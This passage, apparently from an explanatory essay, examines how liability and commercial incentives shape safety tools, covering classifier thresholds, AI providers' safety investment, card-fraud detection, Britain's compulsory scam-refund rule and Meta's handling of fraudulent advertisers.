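# Safety measures that spread because they serve commercial interests, and where that fails

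## Why companies adopt some safety measures and not others

A safety or integrity tool is a technical measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. Examples include card-fraud detectors, content filters on video sites and the training that teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Companies build many of these tools themselves and decide where to use them and how strictly. Their choices depend largely on financial incentives. A company that loses money when a tool is missing has a reason to pay for one. If customers or strangers bear the loss, the company has much less reason to do so, unless a law, a court or a buyer gives it one. Economists and computer scientists have studied this pattern since about 2000, first in computer security and more recently in AI.

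An *externality* is a cost that a decision imposes on someone other than the decision-maker, as when a factory pollutes a river and fishermen downstream lose their catch. *Liability* is the legal duty to pay for a loss, such as a bank's duty to refund a customer for a thief's purchases. A *classifier* is a program that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a category, for instance that an email has a 90 per cent chance of being spam. The classifier's operator chooses a *threshold*, the estimated probability above which the operator acts. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set a threshold of 95 per cent for banning advertisers it suspected of fraud. A *false positive* is a legitimate item that the classifier flags, such as a traveller's hotel bill that a bank's system mistakes for theft.

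### The party that guards and the party that pays

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives do at least as much damage to security as poor technology, which was commonly seen as the main problem. Anderson held that trouble is likely wherever the party able to protect a system would not suffer if the protection failed. For example, patterns of cash-machine fraud differed between countries according to who was liable for it. Medical payment systems, which insurers pay for, fail to protect patients' privacy whenever it conflicts with the insurer's wish to collect information. Laws on digital signatures moved the risk of forgery from the bank that built the system and relied on the signature to the person who had supposedly signed. *Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Schneier, 2005) added the example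 of hospital record systems, which had thorough billing features because administrators specified them, but weaker privacy protection for patients, who had no say in the specification.

The economist Hal Varian gave Anderson an example of an externality. In a denial-of-service attack, someone takes over many poorly protected computers and uses them to flood a website with traffic. Varian observed that a computer's owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect the machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. He proposed charging the cost of such attacks to the operators of the networks that the traffic comes from, who could then press their users to install protection or include it in the subscription.

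Anderson's collection of cases makes the pattern plausible but doesn't measure how much insecurity bad incentives account for. Later writers have applied the same reasoning to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure in which many harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the point to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Whoever deploys an unchecked agent gains speed at once, while the security weaknesses and the loss of trust fall on others or come later. The paper proposes liability as the remedy, because a deployer that has to pay for failures can count the damages it avoids as part of the return on checking.

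### When blocking pays

Incentives also determine how strictly a company runs a tool it already owns. A classifier is rarely certain, so its operator has to choose between two risks. Let *p* be the probability that an item is harmful, *h* the part of the harm that the company itself bears, and *b* the company's cost of blocking a legitimate item. Letting the item through costs the company *p* × *h* on average. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *b*. Blocking therefore pays when

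*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* × (*b* + *h*) > *b*, so the threshold is

*b* / (*b* + *h*)

Elkan (2001) gave the general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Ling and Sheng (2008) derive it step by step in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. The simple form assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. When they have a cost or a benefit, Ling and Sheng subtract the cost of the right decision from the cost of the wrong one and use the differences. A standard classifier acts when the predicted probability reaches 50 per cent, which is the best threshold only if both kinds of error cost the same.

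Missing a fraud and raising a false alarm seldom cost a company the same amount. In Elkan's illustration, a bank is liable for card fraud, so it loses the full amount of any fraudulent payment it approves, while it earns 2 per cent on a legitimate one. Elkan assumes that refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and that refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 4 per cent, but a $50 payment only when it is above about 23 per cent. Elkan notes that it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate.

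In that example, the incentive comes from liability. To see what happens as liability shrinks, suppose a scam costs its victim £400 and each wrongful block costs the bank £20 in staff time and lost goodwill.

| Part of the £400 loss that the bank bears | Calculation | The bank blocks above |
|---|---|---|
| £400 | 20 / 420 | 4.8% |
| £200 | 20 / 220 | 9.1% |
| £5 | 20 / 25 | 80% |
| £0 | 20 / 20 | never, short of certainty |

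All four banks could use the same classifier and still make different decisions. If a payment has an even chance of being a scam, the bank that bears £5 of the loss approves it, because approving costs the bank £2.50 on average and blocking costs £10. The customer's expected loss is £197.50. Improving the classifier would help this bank's customers only if it gave more scams a probability above 80 per cent, the bank's threshold for blocking, whereas a change in the law could move that threshold immediately.

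The rule can also produce too much blocking. If the bank bears the whole £400 but only £2 of the £20 cost of a wrongful block, and the customer stranded at the till bears the rest, the bank's threshold falls to 0.5 per cent. It would be 4.8 per cent if the bank counted everyone's costs. A company that bears the losses from missed harm but few of those from wrongful blocks will therefore tend to flag many innocent people.

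All of this assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and often they are not. Elkan points out that the naive Bayes classifier, a common type, gives estimates too close to zero or one, although it usually ranks items in the right order. Ling and Sheng describe a practical way around the problem, which is to try different thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. In practice, that threshold minimizes costs for whoever supplied the cost figures.

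### A provider and its competing customers

In much of the AI industry, one company trains a model and another offers it to the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one provider and several competing buyers. Its running example is travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot lowers their costs but occasionally does something unsafe, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency then loses reputation or is fined. In the basic version, the provider bears none of these losses.

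The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency separately over the fee for using the model. Each agency then decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally the agencies compete for customers. The probability of an accident falls as safety data grows, quickly at first and then more slowly, following the scaling laws researchers have measured for language models.

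An agency's own choice comes down to a short calculation. Write *N* for the useful data that the provider has already contributed, *k* for the data the agency adds, and *λ* for the price of each data point. Let *s* be the accident cost that training can remove, *β* the speed at which data removes it, and *A* the amount by which the agency's profit falls when its unit costs rise. The agency picks *k* to make *A* × *s* / (*N* + *k*)^*β* + *λ* × *k* as small as possible. The solution is a target for the total:

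*N* + *k* = (*β* × *s* × *A* / *λ*)^(1 / (1 + *β*))

The agency buys whatever the provider's training leaves missing from that total, and nothing if the provider has already passed it.

Competition affects safety investment through *A*. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The agency gains from this, but the industry as a whole doesn't, because the rivals lose those customers. Competing buyers therefore invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. For example, with five firms whose products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm's own profit is about 2.3 times as sensitive to that firm's costs as the industry's total profit is.

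Tsoy's result compares competing firms with the same firms acting together, so it does not show that more competition always leads to more safety. Each additional rival also reduces every firm's profits, which lowers the safety target. Making the firms' products more alike lowers the target at first, then raises it past a certain point.

The provider's safety training, by contrast, benefits every buyer at once, so the return grows with the number of buyers. In a large market, the provider may do so much that the agencies add nothing. But it receives that return only through fees. If the agencies pay by subscription and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider collects half of what its safety work is worth to the agencies while bearing the whole cost. It may then invest less than would maximise the industry's profit. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more,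 but each negotiates alone, and the bargaining does not produce the extra payment.

Tsoy adds to Anderson's treatment of liability by distinguishing shifted liability from new liability. If a regulator shifts part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the level of safety stays the same, because the provider recovers the money through higher fees. New liability on the provider raises investment when training can prevent most of the accidents. When it cannot, the extra cost lowers profits and may reduce investment. Two companies that negotiate a price can adjust it to offset a shift in liability. Who bears the liability matters most for people who cannot do this. A bank's customer has no comparable negotiation with the bank, and the victim of a scammer who used a chatbot has no contract with anyone in the chain.

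The model consists of theorems about idealised firms and contains no data on real ones. It excludes catastrophic risks and covers only lesser errors that more training data can reduce. Its main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, which Tsoy adds in an appendix. The most important limit is that the agencies invest in safety because they lose something when accidents happen. When *s* is zero, as it is for a harm that nobody ever traces back to the firm, the target is also zero. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum standard would raise safety investment, assuming perfect enforcement, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

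### Whether profit can fund safety

Some in the industry hold that customers will pay for trustworthiness, so a company can fund safety from the revenue it brings. Their leading example is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose founders left its rival OpenAI partly over safety. "Businesses value trust and reliability," its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. A manager at the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they considered the model more secure. Amodei also argues that companies that depend on consumers' attention and advertising have a reason to make their products addictive, while business customers want a tool that behaves predictably. Anthropic still spent more cash than it took in during 2025, but Mowshowitz (2026), in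 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent.

It is harder to say how much of that revenue came from safety. Kahn reports that Claude won business customers largely because it performed better at the tasks they cared about, especially coding. Anthropic's sales team treats safety as nearly the same thing as reliability, meaning that the model follows instructions and rarely makes things up. Buyers benefit directly from that reliability and from a model that keeps company secrets, but much less from a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, which mainly spares them embarrassment.

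Anderson had a more general reason for doubt, taken from the economist George Akerlof. If a market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which, buyers will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, buyers notice that only bad cars are on sale, and the price drops to $1,000. Anderson argued that security products have the same problem. Safe AI models may have it too, because a customer can see fairly quickly whether a model writes working code, but much less easily whether it would hold out against a determined attacker.

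Independent testing is the obvious remedy, and Kahn notes that public safety benchmarks did support the view that Claude was more secure. It matters who pays the tester, though. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the vendor pays, and Anderson found that vendors shopped around for the most lenient laboratory. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal study of responsibility for AI systems, suggests that insurers could instead tie the price of liability cover to specific safety practices, as they already do for cyberattacks. An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a model, so it has more reason to judge accurately than a laboratory paid by the vendor.

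Safety work also costs money that rivals may choose not to spend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. Amodei said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that Anthropic faces "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes things harder still. The company's legal form is meant to help. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Mowshowitz nevertheless judges that the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains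 that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Some of that imbalance is expected because a prospectus exists to warn investors, but it does show whose losses a company has to account for when it raises money.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies also use protective technology to fend off regulation, in two ways. The first is to avoid falling under an existing rule. A messaging service that encrypts conversations so that even it cannot read them protects its users' privacy, and it also saves the cost of answering government demands for the messages. The second is to influence future laws. AI companies present their evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments. But they also describe the science behind these tests as too young for detailed law, as Anthropic did in 2024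 when it responded to a proposed California safety bill.

Yew and Judge work mainly from companies' public statements, which show that a tool is useful in an argument with regulators but not why the company built it. They also acknowledge that the tools may still protect people. AI companies don't always resist regulation, either. Anthropic endorsed a later California law that requires developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic risks, and Kahn describes the hostility it faced in Washington as a result. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, came to the opposite conclusion to Yew and Judge and accused Anthropic of playing up dangers to win rules that it was best placed to meet.

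The same tool can help sell a product, protect its users and ward off regulators. The disagreement is about whether anything in the market makes a company pay for harm to people who are not its customers. The answer varies from one tool to the next, and three questions help to settle it in a given case. The first is who pays for the tool, and what loss or lost sale the payer hopes to avoid. The second is whose losses are missing from the payer's *h*, and whose wrongly blocked payments or videos are missing from its *b*. The third is how the payer's interest changed the tool's design, the threshold at which it acts, or the ways the company later used it.

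## Card-fraud detection and the scams banks did not have to refund

When a thief uses a stolen card number to take £400 from an account, the bank usually has to refund the customer. Until October 2024, British banks had no general duty to refund a customer who was tricked into transferring the same £400 to a swindler, and American banks usually still have none. Banks began buying software to combat card fraud in the early 1990s, but many took transfer scams seriously only when the scams started to cost them money.

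### How a card payment gets its score

When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal sends a request to the issuer, the bank that supplied the card, and the issuer has to answer while the customer waits. The request contains a few facts, such as the amount, the time, the kind of shop and its location. The fraud detector turns these into *features*, the numbers that a classifier works with. Some features describe only the payment. Others compare it with the cardholder's habits by measuring, for example, how far the amount is from the usual one, how far away and how long ago the last purchase was, or whether the customer has used this kind of shop before. To make these comparisons, the issuer keeps a profile of each card and updates it after every purchase. *HNC Software and MasterCard to Use Neural Network Technology for Fraud Detection* (1998) describes one such system, which used cardholder,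 merchant and geographical data.

The classifier then weighs the features. A very simple one adds up points to get a total, *z*, and converts it into a probability:

probability of fraud = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary purchase starts at −6 points, which gives a probability of fraud of about 0.25 per cent. Buying abroad adds 2 points, spending ten times the customer's average adds 2.5, and an unfamiliar kind of shop adds 1.5. A foreign purchase that is otherwise normal comes to −4, or 1.8 per cent. One with all three features comes to 0, or 50 per cent. The program adjusts the points until its estimates fit, as closely as possible, past payments that the bank has marked as fraudulent or genuine.

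A neural network stacks many of these sums in layers, each feeding the next, so it can learn which combinations of facts matter. For example, a purchase in Spain is less suspicious if the customer bought a plane ticket the week before. A single sum can't take that into account unless a programmer adds the combination by hand.

The issuer approves the payment if the score is low and declines it if the score is high. If the score falls in between, the issuer can query the payment, for instance by phoning the customer or passing the case to an analyst. A query costs less than a refusal, so it is worth making at a lower probability of fraud. The issuer sets these limits according to how much of the loss it bears, as in the threshold rule of the previous section. An analyst can do little with a score alone, so the makers of one leading system added a feature that listed the reasons behind each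 score, according to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*.

### Why the issuers bought it

By 1992, criminals had learned to defeat the physical protections on payment cards, and counterfeits were spreading. That year, the San Diego company HNC Software launched Falcon, a system for detecting card fraud. *Evolution of Fraud Analytics* (Horan, 2014) dates the modern age of payment-fraud prevention to Falcon's launch, although Horan worked for FICO, the analytics company that later bought HNC.

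Falcon had to be trained on examples of fraud, and a single bank had too few. Machine Learning Times reports that a small group of competing banks agreed to combine their data under HNC's lead, at a time when almost 1 per cent of card transactions were fraudulent. That figure is best treated as rough, since it comes from a much later retelling. Self-interest explains the agreement well enough, although the same account presents it as a triumph over the banks' capitalist instincts. When a gang copies cards from twenty banks, each bank sees only a few of the cases, and a model trained on all the cases saves money for all twenty.

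The product spread quickly. When HNC signed its first Canadian customer, it already had contracts in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, according to American Banker's *Canada Trust Co. signs pact to use HNC system*. American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported in the late 1990s that 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon, as did most of the top 50 in the United States. By October 2001, HNC's products helped to screen 85 per cent of American credit-card transactions, according to BenefitsPRO's *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001). Today, FICO's *Fraud Prevention* says Falcon covers more than 4 billion cards and has saved issuers tens of billions of dollars. The savings figure is the seller's own estimate, and other changes, such as chips in cards, also made card fraud harder.

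The *BenefitsPRO* article covered HNC's announcement of a version of Falcon for detecting money laundering, which came nine years after the original. A bank does not normally lose its own money when a customer launders cash through it. The delay fits the idea that banks paid first for protection against their own losses, though one launch date is weak evidence.

### Cash machines in two countries

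Banks that can refuse refunds also buy security equipment, but they may want it for a different purpose. Ross Anderson found this when he compared American and British cash machines in the early 1990s.

In the United States, a Citibank customer named Dorothy Judd denied making withdrawals charged to her account. A court held that Citibank could not simply insist that its systems were infallible, because no customer could ever prove otherwise. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks faced no such requirement. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes how they told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

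Some of those customers were telling the truth. A bank clerk in Hastings issued himself an extra card for a housewife's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank harassed her when she complained, and the theft came to light only because the clerk felt guilty and confessed. English banks also reasoned that a computer fault would scatter false withdrawals at random around the country, so they blamed withdrawals near a customer's home on the customer's carelessness. But thefts by local branch staff also happened near the customer's home, and each one strengthened the banks' belief in their own systems. Because the banks kept no central record of complaints, they could not look for patterns in the fraud.

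American banks bore the losses but spent less on security than British banks, according to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*. British banks and building societies used security modules, tamper-resistant computers that handle customers' PINs so that the bank's own programmers never see them. Most American banks did the same job in ordinary software, which is cheaper but easier for an insider to abuse. Anderson concluded that the modules served mainly as evidence that British banks could use when fighting customers' claims. For American banks, the modules' only benefit was security, which most judged not worth the price. Where American banks faced higher risks, as in New York and Los Angeles, they used cameras at the machines to settle disputes. Unlike a security module, which only helps the bank argue that its system could not have failed, a photograph can show that the customer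 was right.

In America, false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year, too little to justify any serious security programme. But British bankers predicted that automatic refunds would bring a huge number of false claims.

Anderson wrote in 2001, without giving figures, that American banks suffered much less fraud than European ones and spent their smaller budgets more effectively. Later writers cite the 1993 paper for higher British losses per head, but it contains no national totals and describes the business impact of cash-machine losses as hard to quantify. Anderson had unusual access to evidence of how the systems failed, partly because customers suing the British banks had hired him as their expert, which also gave him a side in the dispute. His evidence is good on how the British banks behaved and on what equipment each country's banks bought, but the size of the difference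 in fraud remains unknown.

### Losses the banks refund and losses they don't

Thirty years later, the computer scientist Tyler Moore tried to quantify the same idea in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*. He divided the types of crime reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) into those where intermediaries such as banks and payment companies usually bear the loss and those where the victim usually does. For 2023, he reports losses of $628 million in the first group and $11.5 billion in the second, about 18 times as much.

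The table shows all four categories in Moore's first group and the four largest in his second. The last column is the reported loss divided by the number of complaints.

| Type of crime, 2023 | Who usually bears the loss | Complaints | Reported loss | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods not delivered or not paid for | Intermediary | 50,523 | $310m | $6,100 |
| Card and cheque fraud | Intermediary | 13,718 | $174m | $12,700 |
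| Identity theft | Intermediary | 19,778 | $126m | $6,400 |
| Phishing | Intermediary | 298,878 | $19m | $63 |
| Investment scams | Victim | 39,570 | $4,570m | $115,500 |
| Business email compromise | Victim | 21,489 | $2,947m | $137,100 |
| Technical-support scams | Victim | 37,560 | $925m | $24,600 |
| Romance and confidence scams | Victim | 17,823 | $653m | $36,600 |

Phishing means tricking people into revealing passwords or card details. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or a manager and gets a firm to pay a false invoice.

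Moore also describes being cheated himself. In April 2024 he received a PayPal request for $789.99 from a "Loretta Simmons", took it for one of his wife's purchases and paid it. He discovered the mistake the next evening and opened a dispute, which PayPal closed 18 minutes later because he had authorised the payment. PayPal advised him to contact the seller, who was the swindler. The payment took more than another day to clear, so Moore thinks he would probably have stopped it if PayPal had promptly suggested calling his bank. PayPal had built its process to establish whether it owed a refund, and once it decided it didn't, it had little reason to do more.

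The $11.5 billion needs correcting, because the categories Moore lists for the second group add up to only $9.7 billion. Judging by the figures in IC3's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, the total also includes categories missing from his table, mainly data breaches ($1.3 billion in all) and the impersonation of officials ($394 million). Without them, the second group's losses are still about 15 times the first group's, so the main finding holds.

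A more serious problem is that the figures cover only what victims chose to report. A customer whose bank has refunded a stolen-card payment has much less reason to tell the FBI than someone who has lost their savings. Reports to IC3 therefore probably understate card fraud more than they understate investment scams, which exaggerates Moore's contrast. The categories can also be inconsistent. Reported phishing losses fell from $160 million in 2022 to $19 million in 2023, and since phishing is often the first step in another crime, the same theft could reasonably appear under more than one heading.

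The crimes also differ in ways unrelated to liability. An investment scam can take everything a person owns, whereas a card has a spending limit. CyberScoop reports that in the FBI's data for 2025, most money from investment and technical-support scams left through cryptocurrency, and most from business email compromise left by wire transfer. Scams are also harder for a bank to detect, because the real customer makes the payment and often insists that it is genuine. Lawmakers may have made banks liable for exactly the crimes they can control, in which case the lower losses would partly explain the liability. Leaving out investment scams and business email compromise, the two largest categories, reduces the ratio from about 15 to 3.5.

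Moore partly answers this by arguing that the law should place each loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply, which he accepts will not always be a bank. A money-transfer office usually cannot know what a payment is for, and a ransom paid in Bitcoin may pass through a cryptocurrency exchange but no bank. For business email compromise, he thinks the bank should clearly bear the loss, because most victims have never seen the trick before, while their bank has seen it for years and can tell which payments look unusual.

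He also argues that criminals have moved towards crimes that banks do not pay for. Between 2021 and 2023, reported investment losses tripled while card and cheque fraud stayed level, as his argument would predict. Both have grown since then. In IC3's list of the costliest crimes of 2025, investment scams reached $8.6 billion, up 88 per cent on 2023, and card and cheque fraud reached $282 million, up 62 per cent. These types of crime differ in more than who is liable, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of liability. A better test is to change who pays for one crime and see how banks respond, as Britain has done.

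### Britain makes the banks pay

In Britain these swindles are called *authorised push payment* (APP) scams, because the customer authorises the payment and "pushes" it to the criminal's account. Victims lost £460 million to them in 2023. By then many large banks had signed a voluntary refund code, and its members returned 68 per cent of their customers' losses that year. Most firms outside the code returned far less, 17 per cent on average.

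The Payment Systems Regulator made refunds compulsory from October 2024. A customer's bank must normally repay an eligible victim within five working days, up to £85,000 per claim, and can deduct an excess of up to £100. It then recovers half the refund from the bank that received the money. A bank can refuse if the customer ignored warnings or was otherwise too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that send money through Britain's two main systems for same-day transfers. It excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

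The equal split changed incentives most for the banks receiving the money. Scammers often collect it through the account of a *mule*, a person who lets criminals use their account. The mule's bank is well placed to notice money arriving from strangers and leaving within minutes, but before 2024 it generally paid nothing towards refunds. For a sending bank outside the voluntary code, half of each refund was also largely a new cost. A bank that had already been refunding its customers in full could now recover half, so in theory it had slightly less reason to stop outgoing scam payments but much more reason to stop incoming ones.

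### What happened in the first year

The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to find out whether the rule worked. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, a survey, and monthly data requested from 23 banks and other payment firms that together handle 95 per cent of the main system's payments. It compares the rule's first year, October 2024 to September 2025, with April to December 2023. It leaves out the months in between because firms knew by then that the rule was coming and may have begun to prepare.

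Victims often take months to realise they have been scammed, so the most recent scams were still missing from the data. To make the periods comparable, the consultants counted only scams reported within six months, which made up about 80 per cent of the value in the earlier period. They also adjusted for a yearly peak in summer. On that basis, the value of scams was 21 per cent, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, then rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly because of lower-value scams such as sales of goods that never arrive.

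The rule affected every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. Frontier Economics instead compared firms by how much new liability they faced, and found that fraud fell most where it was greatest. At the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments, the rate fell by between 52 and 94 per cent. At the five with the lowest rates, it fell by at most 23 per cent, and at some it did not fall at all. The pattern was similar for scam money sent, where the five firms with the highest rates cut them by 43 to 88 per cent.

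Some of that improvement would have happened under any law, because firms selected for having an unusually bad period tend to do better in the next one. The weaker firms may also have been catching up with the others. Some of them probably benefited from a separate service that warns customers when a payee's name doesn't match the account. The largest banking groups had offered it since 2020, and it expanded to more firms in October 2023 and again in October 2024, the month the refund rule began.

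The interviews make it more likely that the rule itself was a cause. One firm outside the old code said its chief executive had ordered a review of its fraud controls because of the new liability, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". The firm added machine-learning models, delays on risky payments and checks on incoming money, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Other firms moved from simple limits on payment size to scores that account for the type of scam and the customer's own risk, much as card issuers had done long before. Some set up specialist teams to call customers and talk them out of payments, which staff called "breaking the spell". Members of the old code more often said the rule had sped up work they were already doing, especially on mule accounts. Firms had some reason to overstate the policy's results or their own efforts, but what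 they said fits the differences between firms.

In 2023, the regulator also began publishing each large bank's record on scams. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but few named them as a reason to invest, and Frontier Economics found no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. Having to pay refunds had much more effect than the published figures did.

### Who gained and what it cost

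The share of losses that firms refunded across all these scams, including those outside the rule, rose from 54 to 65 per cent. Because there was less fraud, the firms' total refund bill stayed about the same. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44–56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud.

Frontier Economics subtracts those costs from the £73 million fall in fraud and reports a net benefit of £17–29 million a year. Refunds do not enter the sum, since they only move a loss from the victim to the banks. Two further adjustments make the result less certain:

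| | Effect per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in scams less firms' added costs | £73m − £44–56m | £17–29m |
| Add an estimated fall in scams not yet reported | + £18m | £35–47m |
| Count the whole rise in international scams against the rule | − £39m | −£4m to £8m |

The last step assumes that the rule caused the entire rise in international scams, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Nobody knows the true share, but those losses had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, and most of the people interviewed thought that criminals were moving to payments the rule does not cover. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but that rise began before the rule, and many firms already include these payments in their figures for the main result. However, Frontier Economics expects that fraud would have grown without the rule,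 partly because criminals now use AI to deceive people, so the comparison with 2023 may understate the benefit. The calculation also leaves out victims' distress and the inconvenience to customers when banks delay their genuine payments.

So far, as in America, little evidence supports the old fear that customers would be careless or dishonest. Firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, and 0.5 per cent because the claim was fraudulent. Several firms suspected more false claims than they could prove. Only 24 per cent of consumers had heard of the rule in early 2025, which limits how far it could have changed their behaviour.

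Customers' treatment still depends heavily on where they bank. Refund rates ranged from 21 to 94 per cent of losses, partly because firms record the data differently and the share of scams that the rule doesn't cover varies between them. Firms also use their discretion differently. One refused more than a quarter of claims because it judged the customer careless, while others never used that exception. Firms outside the old code deducted an excess in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent among its members. The Payment Systems Regulator says that firms now refund 97 per cent of claims within the rule's scope, while Frontier Economics cites 88 per cent for the first year. The regulator plans to consult on making the treatment of customers more consistent.

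### The banks' objections

The banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), disputes that fraud is falling. It counts scams when a bank closes the claim, and on that measure APP fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025. It argues that counting by the date of payment misses romance and investment scams, in which victims may keep paying for months or years before they realise they are being deceived.

Frontier Economics replies that many claims closed in 2025 concern payments made before the rule existed. When it counts by the date of the claim and leaves out investment scams, its data and the trade body's broadly agree. That explains the conflicting headlines well, but it does not show how the rule works for investment scams, where it may work least well. One firm that represents victims found that its clients took about 18 months on average to report an investment scam, but the rule requires victims to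 notify their bank within 13 months. If that firm's cases are typical, many of these victims will be too late for a compulsory refund, and their banks will have less reason to stop the payments. This also weakens the £18 million estimate for unreported scams, which is based on the assumption that banks have at least as strong an incentive to prevent slow scams as quick ones.

UK Finance also complains that only banks pay, although most scams start online or through phone networks, for example with an advert on social media. Its members would gain if others shared the bill, but the regulator also wants technology and telecoms companies to do much more, and plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms swindlers use to find their victims. Moore's principle of charging whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply could apply to the platform that shows the advert as well as to the banks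 that send and receive the money, but the British rule charges only the two banks.

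## Meta's detection of fraudulent advertisers

British scam victims often first meet the scammer on a Meta platform. A British regulator found that scams involving the company's products accounted for 54 per cent of the money lost to payment scams in 2023, more than double the figure for all other social platforms combined. Meta's automated detector scores advertisers for fraud, much as a bank scores card payments. But a bank usually loses money when it approves a stolen-card payment, while Meta earns money when it lets a fraudulent advert through.

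Most public knowledge of the detector comes from internal Meta documents that the news agency Reuters reviewed. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* collects the resulting articles, published in November and December 2025. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the documents "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Outsiders can't easily check his claim because Reuters chose the passages. However, its articles do mention managers congratulating staff for reducing scams, and they include Stone's answers to the main charges.

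According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. Its staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these earned the company about $7 billion a year. Stone called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. Meta would tell Platformer only that fraud accounts for less than 10 per cent of revenue (*Meta has a scam problem*). The $7 billion estimate, about 4 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue, is a better guide to fraud because the $16 billion includes ads for illegal gambling and banned products.

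### From score to auction

To buy most ads, a customer needs only a user account, which anyone can open with an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. Advertisers then bid in an automated auction to show their ads. Before the bidding, Meta's classifier estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta bans those that score 95 per cent or higher. Probable scammers who score below that can keep advertising, but since 2024 they have had to pay more than other bidders to win an auction, a surcharge Meta calls a "penalty bid". Meta's personalisation system then matches ads to users' interests, so people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them.

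In a hypothetical example, a suspected scammer would normally pay $10 to show an ad 1,000 times, and the penalty raises that price to $12.50. If the scammer then buys only 700 showings, Meta collects $8.75. A ban would stop all 1,000 showings, and Meta would collect nothing from that advertiser, though it could sell the space to the next-highest bidder. The documents describe the same trade-off, in which Meta sells fewer scam ads but recovers part of the lost revenue by earning more from each one.

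Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalty did some good at a small cost to Meta, which counts against the idea that Meta was simply using it to profit from fraud. The penalty resembles a pollution tax, which discourages a harmful activity by making it more expensive. But governments are supposed to set such a tax according to the harm, whereas Meta sets the penalty itself and keeps the proceeds, and the people who fall for the remaining ads receive nothing.

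### What a 95 per cent threshold implies

Under the threshold rule *b* / (*b* + *h*), a 95 per cent threshold is best only if wrongly banning an advertiser costs Meta 19 times as much as letting a fraudster stay, since 19 / (19 + 1) = 0.95. For example, if a wrongful ban costs Meta $1,900 in lost profit, letting a fraudster stay must cost it $100.

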